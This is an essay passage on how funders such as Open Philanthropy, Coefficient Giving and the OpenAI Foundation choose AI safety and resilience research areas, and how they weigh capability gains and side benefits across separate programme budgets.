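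The same few people chose all 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's call, so the areas could share a blind spot and fail together. Open Philanthropy did want to diversify interpretability research beyond sparse autoencoders, which was sensible given their later results. But it said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well. It also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, even though it said existing approaches might all prove insufficient. A high bar may be right, because most new approaches will be bad.

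A capability test might have been useful in an earlier funding round. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy divided $14.5 million among several research directions, including better human feedback and truthful AI, under *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave both as examples of safety goals that can also bring capability gains.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that any shares resulting from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies would normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. It can still choose a company for its safety work, but if the company succeeds, it normally won't keep the profits, which are one kind of side benefit.

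The OpenAI Foundation's separate programmes for life sciences and AI resilience come closest to the two budgets in the cost-sharing example. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor named a different head for each and confirmed a long-term commitment of $25 billion to the two together. When Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, wrote *Resilience in the age of AI*, the programme had more than $130 million in grants close to completion. Zaremba says it will start with biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, because these areas combine large near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. The essay explains this choice of areas but gives no test for judging individual grants on side benefits or capability gains.

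The health programme is more specific. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets that no single institution has enough reason to pay for. They favour data that is scarce, measures biology directly or follows it across several steps. A brain map could plausibly fit that description, and its proponents could apply to the programme for the medical share of the cost without claiming anything about AI safety.

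The programmes' effects overlap even though the programmes are separate. The health programme pays for data partly so that AI models can make more discoveries in biology, but Zaremba warns that tools that speed up biological research could also make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Someone at the foundation has to check the health grants for capability gains, even though the people who worry most about such gains work on the other budget.
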